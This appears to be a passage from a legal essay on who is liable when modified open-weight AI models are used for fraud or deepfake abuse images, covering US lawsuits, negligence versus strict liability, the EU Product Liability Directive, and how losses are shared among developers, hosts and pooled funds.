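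In July, two more plaintiffs joined the suit, and Stability AI was added as a defendant. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports a new allegation that the app used to make images of the first three plaintiffs relied on Stability AI's tools. This suggests that causation can be hard to establish, because a victim may see only the app or its images and has to find out whose model the app used. The plaintiffs may also need to prove which version of the model it was and whether anybody had modified it.

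They have a better argument on breach than the pensioner does. They allege that Stability AI trained early models on data known to contain child sexual abuse material, introduced stronger restrictions in a later version, and removed them from the next because users disliked them. If Lieff Cabraser's account is right, a safer design was feasible, because the company had already released one. Stability AI told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that it is "categorically wrong" to suggest safety isn't a top priority.

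The first version of Stable Diffusion included a filter meant to block such images, but CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that other developers could make modified versions that bypassed it. The court may therefore have to decide whether those developers' changes, or the crimes of the people who used the modified versions, break the chain of causation. The plaintiffs also rely on federal statutes about child abuse images and trafficking, so the case could end without settling how negligence applies to base models. No ruling on the claims against Stability AI had been reported by early December 2026.

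Two other cases show that a company near the start of the chain can't count on an early dismissal. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which followed the suicide of a 14-year-old chatbot user, Google remained a defendant. Hilbert explains that Google did not run the chatbot but had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

In the other case, artists alleged that by distributing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI had induced other people to infringe their copyrights. The company replied that this amounted to a claim of direct infringement. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that the judge disagreed, because the answer depended on how the model works. The order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* dismissed some of the artists' claims and let others continue. Both rulings came early and decided only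 which claims could proceed, and neither case depended on a derivative made by an unrelated third party.

### Giving a model away

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that a developer that claims to owe strangers nothing because it gave its model away is relying on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. Even if a gift is generous and useful to the public, the ordinary reasons for requiring the giver to take care still apply.

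*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares open-source software to donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, giving contaminated food away rather than selling it did not change the donor's liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. By the same reasoning, open-source developers who want protection should ask a legislature for it and expect it to be limited.

Choi's argument defeats the claim to immunity, but it doesn't show that any particular developer was careless. Tainted food harms whoever eats it even if nobody else does anything wrong, whereas a stripped model harms the pensioner only because somebody misuses it. She therefore still has to prove breach and answer the objection that later crimes caused her harm.

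Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would also hold open models to the same standards as closed ones, except for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. This exception might cover a group like EleutherAI, which trained GPT-J, but probably not Meta or Alibaba.

The usual objection to making developers liable is that nobody will publish weights if they have to pay for strangers' crimes. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, warns that juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and that AI companies may then be unable to get insurance. The richest companies could cover their own losses, but newcomers might not. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out that the benefits of openness include independent oversight and easier entry for startups and researchers, though it also saves adversaries years of work.

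The strength of the objection depends on the liability rule. Suppose the harmless uses of the invented base model are worth 200 units a year, but its developer earns only 20 because it charges nothing. A safeguard that costs 12 units a year would reduce the added harm from 90 units to 50. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that remaining harm however careful it had been. It would pay 62 units to earn 20, so it would not publish the model, and society would lose a net benefit of 138 units a year (200 minus the 62 in harm and safeguard costs).

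Under negligence, the developer could add the safeguard, owe nothing for the remaining harm and still be 8 units better off. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits a developer creates for other people. But the risk of mistaken verdicts raised in the blog still matters. A one-in-five chance that juries would wrongly find this developer careless would add 10 units to its expected costs, enough to stop the release.

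The objection is therefore persuasive against strict liability for strangers' crimes, but much less so against negligence if courts apply it predictably. The rule could also vary by type of harm. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think a single approach to AI would usually be unworkable. A legislature could, for example, keep negligence for general text models and set a stricter rule for image models adapted to undress people in photos.

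### The EU's new product rules

European law protects free software more than Choi would. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on defective products and covers software, including AI. It makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). But it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for its defects.

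A free release may still count as commercial if, for example, a company publishes the weights to attract customers to its paid services. A model whose licence restricts its use may not count as open-source. Courts will have to decide how to classify releases by companies such as Meta and Alibaba, and may also have to decide whether a bare file of weights is a product at all.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, can become its manufacturer, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial under the directive if it increases the risk or changes the hazard, and if it also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not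 foresee.

Removing refusals clearly increases the risk, but the second part of the test, read literally, could leave a base developer worse off for having foreseen the removal. If its risk assessment anticipated the modification, the change might not count as substantial, and the base developer would remain the only manufacturer. Courts could avoid this result by asking what a proper assessment would have foreseen.

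The hobbyist who modified the model in the pensioner's case is unlikely to be liable as a manufacturer anyway, because someone who uploads a free file as a hobby is probably not supplying it commercially. Gomes notes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. The host is probably not liable either, because the online marketplaces the directive can cover are mainly those where consumers buy from traders.

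The directive is stricter about the defence that somebody else committed the crime. Another person's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. A base developer would have to argue instead that its model was safe enough on release and that the modifier introduced the defect.

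The pensioner couldn't recover her savings under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A woman depicted in a fake nude might have a claim if she suffered medically recognised psychological harm. The pensioner would have to claim under her own country's fault-based law. The EU had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but dropped it in early 2025, according to Kierans and colleagues.

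The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which takes the date from a recent correction to the text. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring a product under the new ones. A base model published in November 2026 could therefore fall under the old rules, while a derivative that a company makes from it in January 2027 falls under the new ones.

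All 27 member states must change their national laws by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption around the start of the year. By June, Germany, Finland and Czechia were among the countries that had published draft bills, according to Jones Day, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found many states behind schedule that month. Delay matters to victims because a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law puts it into effect. National laws may not be stricter or looser than the directive, except where it allows them to be.

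### When the modifier can't pay

Suppose an American court finds everyone liable after all. It assigns 50% of the fault for the $20,000 loss to the fraudster, 30% to the modifier, 15% to the base developer and 5% to the host. The fraudster and the modifier, whose shares total $16,000, are missing, so only the developer and the host can pay. Identifying a wrongdoer doesn't always solve this problem. One man accused of using Grok to make images in the xAI case died soon after police charged him.

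Under joint and several liability, each liable party owes the victim the full amount and can then try to recover the others' shares from them. Hilbert notes that courts use this rule when several people's choices produce a harm that can't be separated. The pensioner gets all her money back. If the developer and the host divide the missing $16,000 in proportion to their fault, the developer pays $15,000 in total and the host $5,000.

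Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. The developer pays $3,000, the host pays $1,000 and the pensioner loses the rest.

| Rule | Base developer pays | Host pays | Pensioner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $15,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Proportionate shares | $3,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| Burden of proof on defendants, if they can't prove smaller shares | $15,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
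| Pooled fund | A regular levy | A levy, if it has to join | $0 |

Proportionate liability leaves the pensioner with 80% of the loss, even though she was not at fault at all. Joint liability seems harsh on a developer that has 15% of the fault and must pay 75% of the loss, but it applies only to parties that a court has found at fault, so a careful developer should owe nothing under either rule. Its main drawback is that it magnifies mistakes. If a court wrongly assigned the developer 15% of the fault, the developer would owe $15,000 instead of $3,000, which makes the insurance problem worse. And if the base developer were a volunteer group with no money, the host would have to pay the whole $20,000 for 5% of the fault.

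Superfund, the American hazardous-waste law, deals with sites that many companies polluted over decades. As Hilbert describes it, each contributor is liable for its share of the cleanup, and one that thinks it owes less has to prove it. In the pensioner's case, this rule would probably have the same result as joint liability, because the fraud needed both the base model and the modification, and neither defendant could easily separate out its part. If the court accepted the percentages as proof, the result would be the same as under proportionate liability. Shifting the burden of proof helps a victim who lacks evidence, but it doesn't replace the money a missing defendant would have paid.

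Shifting the burden of proof to developers also works better for some kinds of evidence than others. A company that runs a closed model has records of requests and could show that a fraudster never used it. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, so it might be unable to prove that its model wasn't used, even if the fraudster used a rival's. Hilbert separately proposes that when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, courts should presume a defect unless the company shows that it took adequate care and had no reasonable safer design. This puts the burden on the developer for matters it can document, such as how it trained and tested its model.

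A pooled fund pays victims without waiting for anyone to find the wrongdoer. Hilbert gives two American examples, a vaccine injury fund paid for by a tax on every dose and compulsory insurance that all nuclear operators pay into. The vaccine fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. Similar settlements would help a victim who can't prove which AI model a criminal used. Hilbert intends such funds to supplement claims based on fault, not to replace them.

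Deciding who pays into an AI fund would be difficult because nobody can count the uses of an open-weight model the way vaccine makers can count doses. A levy on large developers would be easy to collect, but careful companies would subsidise careless ones and anonymous modifiers would pay nothing. The fund could charge less to developers whose models do well in tests of modified versions, which would keep some of the incentive that liability provides.

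A fund like this is poorly suited to fraud. It would pay a pensioner who fell for a message written by a model but not her neighbour who fell for one written by a person, and it would often be impossible to tell which kind of message was which. Victims of fake sexual images have a stronger case, since they can usually show that AI made the pictures even if they can't identify the model.

Funds are also useful for disasters too large for any one company to pay for, but they may not cover all the losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for American nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage itself. Unless the government steps in, victims bear any losses above the cap.
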